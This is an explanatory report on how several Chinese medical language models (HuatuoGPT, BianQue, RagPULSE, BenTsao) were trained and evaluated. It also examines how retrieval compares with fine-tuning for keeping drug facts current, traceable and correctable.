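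A model may also learn a teacher model's mistakes more easily than a doctor's. One doctor's odd opinion might appear in a single training example, while a misconception in ChatGPT's weights can appear in hundreds of answers, worded differently each time. Such paraphrases should help a model learn a falsehood, just as paraphrases helped models learn facts in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues. ChatGPT also rewrote the doctors' replies and scored HuatuoGPT's answers, so the same misconception could go uncorrected at every stage, with the doctor's reply in the scoring prompt as the main outside check.

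In many cases nobody could tell which source caused an error. For example, the preprint includes replies to a patient with small blisters on the hands. The version trained on doctors' text and the version trained on ChatGPT's text both suggest eczema, and neither mentions a virus. The full HuatuoGPT also suggests eczema but wrongly says that a viral infection causes it. The error could have come from any of the data sets, from the base model, or from chance in how the model picked its words.

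Screening the training text with another model would catch some errors, but deleting everything it flagged would remove good advice too. *MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 2,116 Chinese medical texts that experts had checked. The models could often tell that a text contained an error but had trouble locating it. They also marked correct statements as wrong, and did so more often when they reasoned for longer or worked in groups.

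In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), from the group behind HuatuoGPT, tested whether a model would inherit a falsehood from its teacher. They invented a drug called AHA-Medicine and had the teacher's answers describe it as the most powerful medicine of 2026. A model earned a reward of 0.5 for repeating this and 1.0 for recognising that the drug was fictitious. A model trained by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, as the first HuatuoGPT was, learned the falsehood and stayed at 0.5. A model trained with their new method reached 1.0. This method trains the model strongly on the teacher's answers at first, then drops each one once the model's own best answer scores at least as well.

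This is encouraging, but the experiment used one invented fact and a scoring rule that already contained the correct answer. If the scorer had used the teacher's answer as the standard, as the first HuatuoGPT's scorer used the doctor's, training would not have discouraged the model from repeating the falsehood. For real drugs, someone has to know that the teacher is wrong before the reward can penalise the error. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), on another Chinese medical model, reports that most of the false statements remaining after training that penalised them seemed to match misconceptions in the model's own weights.

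### HuatuoGPT-II learned from documents

Conversations cover only what patients ask, which leaves out much of medicine. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore collected 5.25 million medical documents in Chinese and English for the next model, described in *HuatuoGPT-II, One-stage Training for Medical Adaption of LLMs*. The documents came from textbooks, encyclopedias, research literature and the web.

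Developers usually continue pretraining a model on such a collection, then fine-tune it on questions and answers. Chen and colleagues argued that changing the training text twice makes a model forget more, so they combined the stages. They had ChatGPT write a question in Chinese that each document could answer, then answer it with the document in its prompt. This put the whole collection into the same form as the fine-tuning data. They also added 142,000 real patients' questions from Huatuo-26M, with answers by GPT-4. The medical data no longer included doctors' replies, which had been central to the first HuatuoGPT.

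The order of training still mattered. At each step, the program drew the next example from source i with probability

P(i) = nᵢ · β^Kᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼ · β^Kⱼ

where nᵢ is the number of unused examples in that source, Kᵢ is its priority and β is 2. If two sources each have 1,000 examples left and their priorities differ by one, the program picks the higher one two times out of three. As that source runs down, its share falls and the other's rises. Training thus moved gradually from web pages through research literature and encyclopedias to books, and finally to the patients' questions.

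A small experiment supports the emphasis on documents. Adding 120,000 document-based pairs slightly raised scores on two pharmacist exams, while adding 120,000 of the GPT-4 answers lowered them. Doctors also gave the new model much higher ratings than the old one had received. Compared with GPT-4 on single questions, the version with seven billion weights won 38%, tied 38% and lost 24%.

Even with more documents, HuatuoGPT-II gave answers that did not always fit the patient. When *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) tested it on real cases of traditional Chinese medicine, it named the same herbal mixture, Tianma Gouteng decoction, in 32 of 60 responses, and gave "acute icteric hepatitis" as the Western diagnosis in 17 cases.

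A textbook page is a better starting point for an auditor than an undated reply from a website because it has a title and an edition. Chen and colleagues also checked that ChatGPT's answers stayed close to the documents. For texts in the same language, they divided the number of distinct words found in both the document and the answer by the number found in either. This check can detect an answer that ignores its document, but not a wrong dose. If the document and the answer each contain 50 distinct words and differ only in "20" and "40", the score is 49/51, or 0.96.

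The developers could have kept a record of which document each answer came from and used it to find every training example based on a withdrawn guideline. Patients would still see no source, because the prompt told ChatGPT not to reveal that it was relying on a reference text, and HuatuoGPT-II learned to answer the same way. To replace the withdrawn guideline, the developers would have to generate new questions and answers and train the model again. Training the smaller version took about four days on eight A100 chips.

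## How BianQue was trained to ask questions

HuatuoGPT learned to question patients from doctors' conversations. BianQue, another Chinese medical model, was developed mainly to ask such questions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023; a different team from the one behind HuatuoGPT-II) observed in *BianQue* that the models of the time gave advice after a single message. Patients seldom describe everything at once, so the advice had to be general, and patients had to work out which parts applied to them.

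Doctors usually ask questions before giving advice. In one of the paper's examples, a parent writes about a nine-month-old baby in hospital with bronchitis and pneumonia. The doctor first asks nine questions, including how long the baby has been coughing, whether there is a fever and which medicines the baby is getting. Chen and colleagues call such a series a chain of questioning. They blame its absence from other models on training examples in which the answer was usually advice. They criticise ChatDoctor, among other models, for assuming that patients can describe their problem clearly.

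### The training conversations

BianQue was trained on BianQueCorpus, a dataset of 2,437,190 samples. Each consists of a conversation up to some point and the doctor's next turn, which the model learns to predict. In one sample, a parent says that a six-year-old has a bowel movement only every ten days or so. The doctor asks whether the stools are dry, and the parent replies that the child passes a lot each time. In the turn to be predicted, the doctor asks whether the stools are formed and how the child is eating. Questions make up 46.2% of the doctors' turns in the corpus, or about 1.13 million, and advice makes up the rest.

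Conversations from consultation websites contain a lot of unwanted text, such as web links, automatic replies and references to missing images. Chen and colleagues removed it, along with private information, using 50 regular expressions (patterns for searching text). By their count, this raised the share of "excellent" data from 82% to 93%. If that rate holds for the whole corpus, about 170,000 samples were still not excellent.

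Doctors on these websites reply briefly, so the developers had ChatGPT write fuller advice. They prompted it to act as a doctor, read the conversation and give an "empathetic, professional, and reasonable" answer. As with HuatuoGPT, the prompt did not require ChatGPT to keep the doctor's choice of drug or dose, so some of the advice may be ChatGPT's own. ChatGPT rewrote only the advice, so the questions are still the doctors'.

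*扁鹊(BianQue)* (2023), South China University of Technology's code repository for the project, includes a small file of examples in the training format, and some of them are bad. In one, the patient's message is just "none", and the reply suggests a lack of vitamins or trace elements. In another, the message is an empty form heading, and the reply recommends herbs that supposedly shrink the blood vessels of tumours. It describes the herbs as fast, harmless and effective even against advanced cancer. The file accompanies the first version of the model, so the developers may have removed such rows later.

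### One training run took 66 hours

The developers released BianQue-1.0 in April 2023 and BianQue-2.0 in June. The first version took about 16 days to train on more than nine million samples, using eight consumer graphics cards. They made the second by fine-tuning all 6.2 billion weights of ChatGLM-6B, an open model that handles Chinese well. The run described in the paper took about 66 hours on eight A800 chips, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. This is about 528 chip-hours, compared with 18 for ChatDoctor's medical training, and each full retraining would require the same amount of computing again.

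BianQue was trained for 25,000 steps of 80 samples each, or 2.0 million samples, about 82% of the corpus. It was therefore trained on most samples once and on some not at all. Like ChatDoctor, it had few examples of rare facts, but it could learn from about 920,000 examples that doctors often reply with a question.

### What the scores measure

Chen and colleagues tested BianQue on four public collections of Chinese medical conversations. The model wrote the next turn at each point in a conversation, and a program compared it with what the doctor had written. The table gives two of their measures. BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of words in the model's reply that also occur in the doctor's. The questioning score, which has a maximum of 1, is meant to show whether the model asks questions when the doctor did.

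| Test collection | BianQue, BLEU-1 | ChatGPT, BLEU-1 | BianQue, questioning | ChatGPT, questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedDialog-CN | 11.12 | 7.61 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| IMCS-V2 | 14.50 | 8.46 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| CHIP-MDCFNPC | 13.41 | 7.52 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| MedDG | 14.86 | 5.11 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

BianQue scores highest on all four test collections, including on the other overlap measures, but the comparison favoured it. If the doctor wrote only "How many days has the baby been coughing?", several paragraphs of advice from ChatGPT will share few words with that question, however good the advice is. The developers also list all four collections among the sources for BianQueCorpus, so BianQue was trained on very similar conversations even if the test conversations were kept out. The developers note in the repository that ChatGPT tends to give advice quickly unless the user tells it to ask one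 question at a time. Such an instruction might have narrowed the gap without any training.

The conversations in these tests were fixed in advance, so nobody answered the models' questions and a model's reply couldn't change what came next. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls this static evaluation. A static test penalises a useful question if the doctor in the fixed conversation gave advice at that point. It also can't show whether the model's questions would have led to a better diagnosis.

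### A problem in the questioning formula

The questioning score combines two ratios in the same way as the F1 score. Let A be the number of turns where the doctor and the model both asked a question, M the number where the doctor asked but the model advised, and S the number where both advised. As printed in the paper, the formula appears to be

score = 2PR / (P + R), with P = A / (A + M) and R = A / (A + S)

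The second ratio looks like a mistake. S counts the turns where the model gave advice at the right time, yet a larger S lowers the score. An ordinary F1 would replace S with W, the number of turns where the model asked a question but the doctor gave advice. The printed formula omits W, so asking at the wrong time does not lower a model's score.

Suppose a test has 200 turns, and the doctor asked a question in 80 of them and gave advice in 120:

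| Model | A | M | W | S | Ordinary F1 | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes some mistakes | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Always matches the doctor | 80 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Always asks | 80 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

For the first model, both ordinary ratios are 60/80, so the score is 0.75. The printed ratios are 60/80 and 60/160, which combine to a score of 0.50. Under the printed formula, a model that never stops asking questions gets a perfect score, higher than that of a model that matches the doctor every time.

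The code that produced the scores may well have used the ordinary formula, in which case the error is only in the paper. The repository has no script for this score, so readers can't check. If the code did follow the printed formula, BianQue's 0.81 on MedDG could be partly due to the model asking too many questions. Even an ordinary F1 is hard to interpret without knowing how often the doctors asked questions. On a test set with the same proportion of questions as BianQueCorpus, a model that always asked a question would score 0.63.

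The score also depends on how a program recognises a question. A function in the repository's demonstration program checks for a question mark or certain Chinese words, including the word for "what". One example reply, which gives advice on a child's fever, uses that word in a phrase meaning "there is no specific drug", so the function would count the advice as a question. The developers may have used a better method for the published scores.

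### Learning when to ask and learning what is true

Chen and colleagues state that they want to improve questioning "rather than providing very professional medical diagnosis or advice", and they warn that nobody has rigorously checked the model's recommendations. Their training data fits this aim, because a model can learn from thousands of different conversations to ask how long a symptom has lasted, even if it remembers none of them well. It can't learn the dose of a rare drug that way. To help BianQue-2.0 answer factual questions better, the developers added drug leaflets, encyclopedia text and answers distilled from ChatGPT.

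In one of the developers' own examples, BianQue-1.0 produces sensible questions but shows little medical knowledge. A user reports insomnia, and the model's questions cover how long it has lasted and what the sleep is like. Its next reply suggests that the user could take some medicine, but when the user asks which one, the reply is that they need a test first. The test is an electrocardiogram, which is an odd first choice for insomnia.

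Asking questions is a learned skill that stays useful when new evidence changes learned facts, such as a dose or a length of treatment. In the conversation about the baby, the doctor says that pneumonia treatment generally takes 10 to 14 days. If a new guideline shortened the course, that sentence would be out of date, but the nine questions would still be worth asking. A more recent system, *TrustMed-RL* (2026), has a prompt that lists the topics for a consultation: the main complaint and its history, then past illnesses, medicines and allergies, surgery, family history, and social circumstances and exposures. The list doesn't include treatments, so it does not need to change when a drug is approved or withdrawn.

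The questions a model learns to ask can go out of date. A new infectious disease gives doctors new exposures to ask about. If regulators found that meltrapine was dangerous to combine with another drug, a model would have to learn to ask patients about that drug. Choosing a good question also takes medical knowledge, which the developers include in their definition of the ability to ask.

But medical knowledge alone doesn't make a model good at asking questions, as Ling (2026) found with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in *From Hindsight to Foresight*. The main test used 181 cases that the model could diagnose when it had all the facts. When it had to request facts one at a time, it got 33.1% right after three requests. Ling then showed it the complete cases, without the diagnoses, and had it pick out the most useful facts. With the first three of these, it got 73.5% right.

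Part of this gap is unavoidable, since nobody can know beforehand which test will come back abnormal. Another part arises because about a quarter of the model's requests were for something it already knew. When Ling gave both methods the same number of facts, the selected facts still led by 63.0% to 33.1%. Even after twelve requests, the model was right in only 52.5% of cases.

Later developers have trained the two abilities separately. For *Baichuan-M3*, they trained one model to question a simulated patient and another to give health advice, then combined the two. In a quarter of the practice consultations, the patient interrupted with a question, often an anxious one. To check facts, a program split the replies into single claims and searched clinical guidelines and other authoritative sources for each. The program could use new evidence throughout training. To save time, it reused earlier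 verdicts for similar claims, and the developers admit that it may confuse claims that differ slightly in dosage.

### Updating, tracing and correcting BianQue

BianQue has no database, so new evidence can reach its answers only through training or what the user types. The developers' download page (*BianQue-2*, posted under the account name scutcyr) showed no change to the weights between the 2023 release and March 2025. A patient who used the model in March 2025 would have got questions about as good as in 2023, but the medical knowledge behind its advice would have been almost two years older.

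The advice is also hard to trace to its source. The example file has columns for the input, the target reply, answer choices and the type of sample, but none for a source or date. The repository doesn't contain the full corpus. As with HuatuoGPT, ChatGPT's rewriting makes it harder to find the doctor's original reply in the public collections. The model's questions are easier to review, because a doctor can usually judge from the conversation alone whether a question was sensible. However, patients' replies contain private details such as age and sex, which Chen and colleagues name as a risk of models that ask questions. An operator who keeps the conversations for audits has to protect them.

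Suppose the developers find that BianQue recommends the herbs for cancer. As with the earlier systems, they can delete the matching samples and repeat the fine-tuning, which here takes 66 hours. A short run on corrected advice would be faster. But Chen and colleagues believe that models ask too few questions because their training examples contain mostly advice. If they are right, training on advice alone could make BianQue ask fewer questions. Shi and colleagues saw a similar side effect when their model learned to give short answers from short training answers. The developers would therefore need to mix in conversations with questions, and afterwards test the questioning as well as the advice.

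One of BianQue's demonstration programs uses separate models to ask questions and give advice. BianQue-1.0 asks up to eight questions. When it stops asking or repeats itself, BianQue-2.0 takes over and writes the advice. Developers could replace BianQue-2.0, or connect it to a medicine database, without retraining BianQue-1.0. They could also change the eight-question limit without any training, because it is set in the code.

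## How RagPULSE answers from a medicine database

RagPULSE is a Chinese system that connects a medical model to a database of drug records. Huang, Xue and colleagues (*Tool Calling*, 2024) built it for conversations in which a patient asks, often over several messages, how to take a medicine or whether it is safe to take with another. They chose retrieval because language models sometimes make facts up and their knowledge goes out of date after training. Unlike ChatDoctor's sample disease record, RagPULSE's record for a medicine has a usage field, which could hold a fact like meltrapine's maximum dose.

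### From a conversation to a record

The database covers 42,764 medicines. Each has a brand name, a generic name (the drug's name regardless of who makes it) and attributes such as usage, adverse reactions and contraindications, which are conditions that rule a drug out for a patient. The software joins the generic name to each attribute and stores the result as a separate item, with its own vector for searching and its own key, a label the program can use to fetch it. Another key fetches the medicine's whole record. Meltrapine, for example, would have one key for its whole record and another for its usage alone.

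To answer a question, the model first condenses the conversation into a short search query. The program fetches the closest matches from the database, and the model then writes its answer from the conversation and the retrieved text.

The query is a "tool call". The prompt describes a tool named search_engine that takes one input, "search keywords". The model writes the tool's name with the keywords in brackets, and the program runs the search. ChatDoctor also used its first prompt to get keywords, but Huang and colleagues trained their model to write them. They collected questions from websites such as Google and Baidu and had GPT-4 write a query for each, which is a form of distillation. The examples they print are not about medicine, so they teach the model how to write a query but no facts about drugs. For "When is there a typhoon in Guangzhou?", for instance, the model learns to write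 "Guangzhou Typhoon Forecast".

### Why the conversation itself makes a poor query

Suppose a patient mentions taking meltrapine for the heart and ibuprofen for a bad back, describes swollen ankles, and then asks, "Can I take two a day?" A search using only that question can't find the right record because the question doesn't name a drug. A search using the whole conversation includes the name, but the conversation's single vector also has to represent the ibuprofen, the back and the ankles. A query such as "meltrapine maximum daily dose" names the drug and leaves out those other details.

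Huang and colleagues compared these options on their own test, MedicineQA. They measured the hit rate at k, which is the share of questions for which the right record is among the first k results. These are the results for the version with seven billion weights (7B):

| Search query | Right medicine first | Right medicine in first 50 | Right attribute first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation so far | 18.33% | 40.33% | 5.33% |
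| The last question | 28.33% | 40.00% | 12.33% |
| Written by the model before query training | 53.00% | 70.33% | 18.00% |
| Written after query training, without a tool call | 58.67% | 78.67% | 19.67% |
| Written after query training, as a tool call | 63.67% | 82.00% | 28.33% |

Fetching more results hardly makes up for a bad query. When the last question is used as the query, the right medicine is missing from the first 50 results in 60% of cases. Most of the improvement comes from having a model write the query, since the medical model could do this fairly well before any special training. The training added almost six points, and the tool call added another five.

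The dialogues in MedicineQA may exaggerate the problem, because physicians edited them so that the answers did not repeat earlier information, while real patients may name the drug again. Still, researchers have found the same pattern outside medicine. *MTRAG* (2025), a test built on conversations about subjects such as finance and government, gives the example of a user who asks who runs Apple and then types "its address?" Searching with several turns often returned the same passages repeatedly. Searching with only the last message worked better, and searching with a version that a model had rewritten as a complete question worked best. With an embedding search, rewriting raised the share of relevant passages found in the first five results from 30% to 37%.

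Keywords may not suit every query, though. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Meng and Ilvovsky, 2026) describes a system that came third among 38 teams in a retrieval competition based on these conversations. Rewriting the user's questions as complete questions improved its results, but turning them into lists of keywords made the results worse by distorting the user's intent and giving rare words too much weight. This is probably less of a problem in a medicine database, where the rare word is usually the drug's name and should have the most weight.

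### The MedicineQA test

To make MedicineQA, Huang and colleagues copied about a million records from medical consultation websites and identified the 200 medicines that came up most often. Five physicians turned selected records into single questions, each about one medicine. GPT-4 expanded each question into a dialogue of several turns, and the physicians revised the dialogues. The test has 300 dialogues, each labeled with the right medicine and the attribute or attributes that contain the answer.

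The 200 medicines make up less than 0.5% of the database and are those patients mention most. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the system finds a rarely used or newly approved drug.

In the results below, "followed instruction" is how often a model wrote its query in the required form. The last column shows ratings of the models' final answers.

| Model | Weights | Followed instruction | Right medicine first | Right attribute first | Right attribute in first 10 | Elo rating |
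|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BianQue2 | 6B | 3.33% | 7.33% | 1.67% | 2.00% | 883 |
| DoctorGLM | 6B | 47.00% | 12.67% | 2.33% | 3.00% | 920 |
| ChatGLM3 | 6B | 92.33% | 27.33% | 8.00% | 9.67% | 999 |
| MING | 7B | 8.00% | 20.00% | 5.67% | 8.00% | 1017 |
| BenTsao | 7B | 16.67% | 33.33% | 12.67% | 18.33% | 913 |
| Baichuan2 | 14B | 98.33% | 52.67% | 26.67% | 38.00% | 1045 |
| QWen2 | 14B | 100% | 57.67% | 25.33% | 30.33% | 1018 |
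| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | not public | 100% | 63.67% | 27.00% | 32.67% | 1072 |
| RagPULSE | 7B | 100% | 63.67% | 28.33% | 33.33% | 1058 |
| RagPULSE | 20B | 100% | 65.67% | 27.33% | 32.33% | 1074 |

RagPULSE found the right medicine far more often than other models of a similar size. Its lead over ChatGPT is much less certain. The larger version of RagPULSE put the right medicine first on 197 of 300 questions and ChatGPT did so on 191, a difference that could easily be chance.

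BianQue2, the second version of the model trained to question patients, followed the instruction in only 10 of the 300 cases. Its training examples all ended with a doctor's question or advice, so they gave it little practice in writing search queries. In *PICOs-RAG* (2025), the models Huatuo and ZiYa similarly tended to answer a medical question instead of expanding it into a better query. BianQue2 also came last of five models in *MedBench* (2024), a set of Chinese medical tests, with a total of 5.3 points compared with 20.4 for PULSE, the model inside RagPULSE. Developers who want to add a database to a model trained on dialogues may therefore have to train it to write search queries first, or use another model to write them.

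### The right medicine but the wrong attribute

Both versions of RagPULSE ranked the right medicine first in about 64% to 66% of cases, but the right attribute first in only 27% to 28%. A longer list of results barely helps, as the smaller version found the right attribute in the first 50 results just 35% of the time. Baichuan2 did better than RagPULSE over the first ten results, finding the right attribute 38% of the time. The benefit of the tool call is also less clear for attributes, because the larger version of RagPULSE did slightly better without it.

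Huang and colleagues show examples in which other models' queries named the medicine but left out what the patient wanted to know. Another possible cause is that the information isn't always in the expected field. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, searched official US drug labels for 1,416 contraindications from a medical database. The labels' Contraindications sections named only 2.6% of them, while the complete labels named 22.9%. Most of the additional ones were in sections on warnings, precautions and particular groups of patients. Even the complete labels missed many, partly because the database often records a narrow type of disease where a label names a broader one. If a patient asks whether they can take a drug with kidney disease, a search limited to contraindications could miss a warning elsewhere in the same record.

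Developers could avoid this by giving the model the whole record, but then the model has to find the relevant sentence itself. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions on 700 US drug labels, which averaged 46 passages each. On questions about a single section, GPT-5.2 got 29% right from memory, 54% with the whole label and 82% with only the right passage. However, the best search method, which combined keywords with embeddings, ranked the right passage first only about 58% of the time. Keywords alone did so 56% of the time, and the better of two embedding models 42%. RagPULSE's database stores vectors, so adding a keyword search might improve its results.

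### What the Elo ratings measure

The Elo system comes from chess. It estimates players' strength from the results of their games, and here the players are models and GPT-4 decides which of two answers is better. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After each comparison, the program changes A's rating to

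R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

where S_A is the actual score and K sets the size of the change. A model therefore gains more by beating a strong opponent than a weak one.

The larger RagPULSE is rated 1074 and ChatGPT 1072, which gives RagPULSE an expected score of about 0.50, so the two are level. Against BianQue2, rated 883, RagPULSE's expected score is about 0.75. Huang and colleagues don't give their value of K. If it were 32, a common choice in chess, a single win by ChatGPT over RagPULSE would move both ratings by about 16 points and reverse their order.

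Because some of the other models could not retrieve evidence reliably, Huang and colleagues also gave every rival the correct record, while RagPULSE had to use whatever it had found. Failed searches therefore don't explain BianQue2's low rating. RagPULSE may have matched ChatGPT despite this disadvantage because its medical training made up for the missing records, or because GPT-4's ratings depended little on whether the facts were right. Without a count of factual errors, we can't tell which. GPT-4 had also drafted the test dialogues and written RagPULSE's training queries, so its tendencies affected the training, the test and the judging.

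### RagPULSE's weights also contain medicine

Although RagPULSE looks up its facts, its developers also trained the model extensively. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenMEDLab* that PULSE had continued pretraining on 12 billion tokens and fine-tuning on another 8 billion, from sources such as textbooks, guidelines, health records and consultations. Hospital specialists then ranked the model's answers, and the developers used these rankings for reinforcement learning, whereas HuatuoGPT's developers had relied on ChatGPT for the scores. In addition to this training, RagPULSE's developers trained it on search queries.

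The training helps the model understand patients, who often use everyday words instead of medical terms, and write a suitable reply. The database supplies facts about individual medicines. But PULSE must also have learned a good deal about common drugs from the textbooks and guidelines it was trained on, and editing a database record doesn't remove this knowledge from the model's weights.

A database is especially useful for facts that ordinary text often leaves out. Rayeed and colleagues found that Wikipedia articles named 20% of the diseases that a drug treats but only 10% of its contraindications. Models answering from memory showed a similar gap. On five-option questions, where guessing gets 20%, the Qwen2.5 models' accuracy on what drugs treat rose from 32% for the smallest version to 50% for the largest, while their accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22% and 27%. When the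 drug's label named the condition, giving models a passage from the label instead of one from Wikipedia and research abstracts raised accuracy on contraindications from 40.0% to 55.8%. When the label didn't name the condition, accuracy fell by about five points.

### BenTsao's developers trained models to fill in a lookup

The Harbin Institute of Technology group that developed BenTsao used a stricter kind of query. In *Knowledge-tuning Large Language Models with Structured Medical Knowledge Bases*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained models to name an entity, such as a disease or drug, and then one of its attributes. A program looks up exactly that pair. One example question describes a five-year-old boy with an ear infection and asks which treatment is recommended. The model writes "Pediatric Acute Otitis Media" and "Treatment Plan", and the program returns a record that lists observation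 and several antibiotics. The model answers from this record, which the program attaches to the answer.

The training data consisted of medical records and matching questions and answers, which ChatGPT wrote and medical experts corrected. Training minimised the sum of four losses:

L = L_entity + L_attribute + L_answer with record + L_answer without record

Each term is a next-word loss, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The last term trains the model to answer from its weights when the lookup finds nothing. Such an answer comes without a record, and a reader could take that as a sign to be more careful.

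The better of two models, based on the open model Bloom, named the right entity 86.7% of the time and found the right record 71.4% of the time. BM25 found the right record 54.9% of the time, and embedding search only 2.6%. These results aren't comparable with RagPULSE's 28% for attributes, because ChatGPT wrote each question from the record and there was no long conversation to condense.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Bloom on the questions and answers alone, without the lookup. Two medical professionals then rated answers to 200 questions from 1 to 3:

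| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom before this training | 1.82 | 1.83 |
| Fine-tuned on questions and answers | 1.81 | 1.88 |
| Trained to use the lookup | 2.41 | 2.42 |
| The same, when it found the right record | 2.72 | 2.57 |
| ChatGPT | 2.71 | 2.59 |

Fine-tuning alone barely changed the ratings, while the lookup improved them a lot. However, the raters judged helpfulness by the relevant record rather than their own expertise, which favoured a model that had been given that record. The dataset also had only 7,449 examples in total and didn't present each fact in many different wordings. Successful training on new facts seems to require that variety.

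The lookup also worked for diseases and drugs that were not in the training examples. This suggests that a model can use a new drug's record without further training, as long as it can identify the drug's name in the question.

### Updating, tracing and correcting RagPULSE

If regulators cut the maximum dose of meltrapine, an editor of RagPULSE's database can change the usage field and have the program recompute the vector for that item. This takes one short calculation, whereas repeating BianQue's training would take 66 hours on eight chips. If several companies sell meltrapine under different brand names, the editor may have to change several records.

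Huang and colleagues did not test updating, even though outdated knowledge was one of their reasons for using retrieval. They don't report changing a record and asking the question again, or adding a new drug, and they don't describe any dates in the records. Their hit rates do suggest how often the model would receive an edit, such as a corrected dose. On questions like those in MedicineQA, the smaller RagPULSE would receive the corrected field about 28% of the time if the program passed on only the top-ranked attribute, and about 64% of the time if it passed on the whole record of the top-ranked medicine. In the remaining cases, the model could still answer with the old dose from its weights.

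The keys make RagPULSE's answers easier to trace than those of ChatDoctor, whose program cut web pages into sections by length. An operator can log the query, the key of each retrieved item and the answer. The log also needs a copy of the retrieved text, because an editor may change the record before a reviewer opens it. Huang and colleagues don't describe keeping such a log or showing sources to patients.

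Suppose RagPULSE still answers "40 mg" after the change. If the log shows the retrieved field contains 40 mg, an editor missed a record and can correct it without affecting any other drug. If the model searched for ibuprofen by mistake, the database may be correct. The developers then have to improve the search or train the model to write better queries, and retest it on other medicines. If the field contains 20 mg, the model did not follow the record, and further edits to the database won't help.

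## Head-to-head tests of trained and retrieved knowledge

The models compared with RagPULSE differed from it in size, base model and training, so their scores don't show whether training or retrieval gives more correct answers. Separating the two effects requires testing with and without each method while keeping everything else the same. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) did this with two small models from Google. Gemma 3 4B is a general model with four billion weights, and MedGemma 4B is a version of it that Google adapted to medical text and images.

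### Two small models and 1,273 exam questions

The questions came from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each has four possible answers, so random guessing would get about 25% right. Both models answered all 1,273 test questions with and without retrieved text. They answered each question three times, and Buskila counted the most frequent answer.

| Model | Correct answers | Accuracy |
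|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 591 | 46.4% |
| Gemma 3 with retrieval | 602 | 47.3% |
| MedGemma with retrieval | 654 | 51.4% |
| MedGemma | 678 | 53.3% |

The medical model scored 6.8 points higher than the general one. Retrieval raised the general model's score by 0.9 points and lowered the medical model's by 1.9.

Buskila checked these differences with McNemar's test, which compares two systems question by question. Questions that both systems get right, or both get wrong, can't separate them, so the test uses only the rest. If only the first system is right on b questions and only the second is right on c, then

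χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Gemma alone was right on 144 questions and MedGemma alone on 231. If the models were equally good, each should be right on about half of these 375 questions, and χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The actual value is 86² / 375, or 19.7, which equally good models would reach or exceed less than once in 10,000 tests.

Gemma answered 156 questions correctly only with retrieved text and 145 only without it (χ² = 0.33). For MedGemma, the counts were 124 and 148 (χ² = 1.9). Neither difference is significant. The retrieved text still changed whether Gemma was right on 301 questions, almost a quarter of the test, and the models' answers varied too little between repeats for chance to explain most of these changes.

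### What the exam left untested

Buskila concludes that someone building a small medical system will gain more from a medical model than from retrieval. That may be true for exam questions, but the experiment doesn't settle whether ChatDoctor's training on dialogues or its retrieval is the better method. MedGemma's extra training was not mainly on conversations between doctors and patients, so its lead isn't evidence that such conversations teach a model medicine. Buskila also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the exam questions during training.

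The retrieved text was an odd choice for the task because it explained the answers to different questions, from Indian medical entrance exams, and an explanation written for one question may be of little use for another. Buskila left out the questions and answer options to avoid giving answers away. The program also searched with the whole question and all four options, three of which are wrong, so it could easily fetch text about the wrong disease. It found at least one passage for 96% of questions, but Buskila doesn't report how often a passage contained the answer. The result could therefore be due to a poor search, a poor collection or a model that used good passages badly.

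Buskila suggests two possible reasons for the weak result. Exam questions often describe a patient and ask for the diagnosis or the next step, which a model has to work out from several findings, so looking up one fact may not be enough. A model with four billion weights may also have trouble processing three passages while solving the case.

The exam also doesn't test currency. It covers established medicine, so a model loses little if its knowledge is a year or two old.

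### Textbooks helped on the same questions

In *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering*, Sultana, Moosa and colleagues (2026) used the same 1,273 questions but retrieved passages from medical textbooks. Their main model was Med42, a medical version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights. It scored 55.5% without retrieval and 60.5% with the best retrieval set-up. This gain is very unlikely to be due to chance (McNemar's test, p = 0.0003).

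Their search was also more careful. The model first condensed each case into a phrase of 8 to 12 words in textbook language, much as RagPULSE condenses a conversation. The program then fetched up to 150 passages, and a second model read each one alongside the question to pick the best six. Each passage ended at the end of a sentence and stayed within one section of a textbook. When Sultana and colleagues instead cut the textbooks into pieces of fixed length, as Buskila had done with the explanations, the results were about the same as without retrieval.

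But Med42 gained almost as much from reasoning step by step before answering. It scored 59.7% this way without any textbooks, although it took nearly four times as long as the best retrieval set-up. Adding retrieval to this reasoning did not significantly improve the score, and one set-up lowered it to 57.1%. Some set-ups also lowered the score of a general model, Gemma 3, from 55.9% to as low as 53.7%. The 60.5% figure is probably slightly inflated, because it is the best of many results on the test questions themselves.

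### When the answer is in the collection

Retrieval does far better than training when the answer is certainly in the collection and unknown to the model. Ovadia and colleagues created these conditions in 2023 with 910 questions about US events from August to November of that year, after their models' training had ended. They had GPT-4 write the questions from Wikipedia passages and used the same passages for both training and retrieval.

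| Model | Original | Trained on the passages | Trained with ten paraphrases | Original with retrieval | Trained with paraphrases, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama2-7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% | 52.0% |
| Orca2-7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% | 82.6% |

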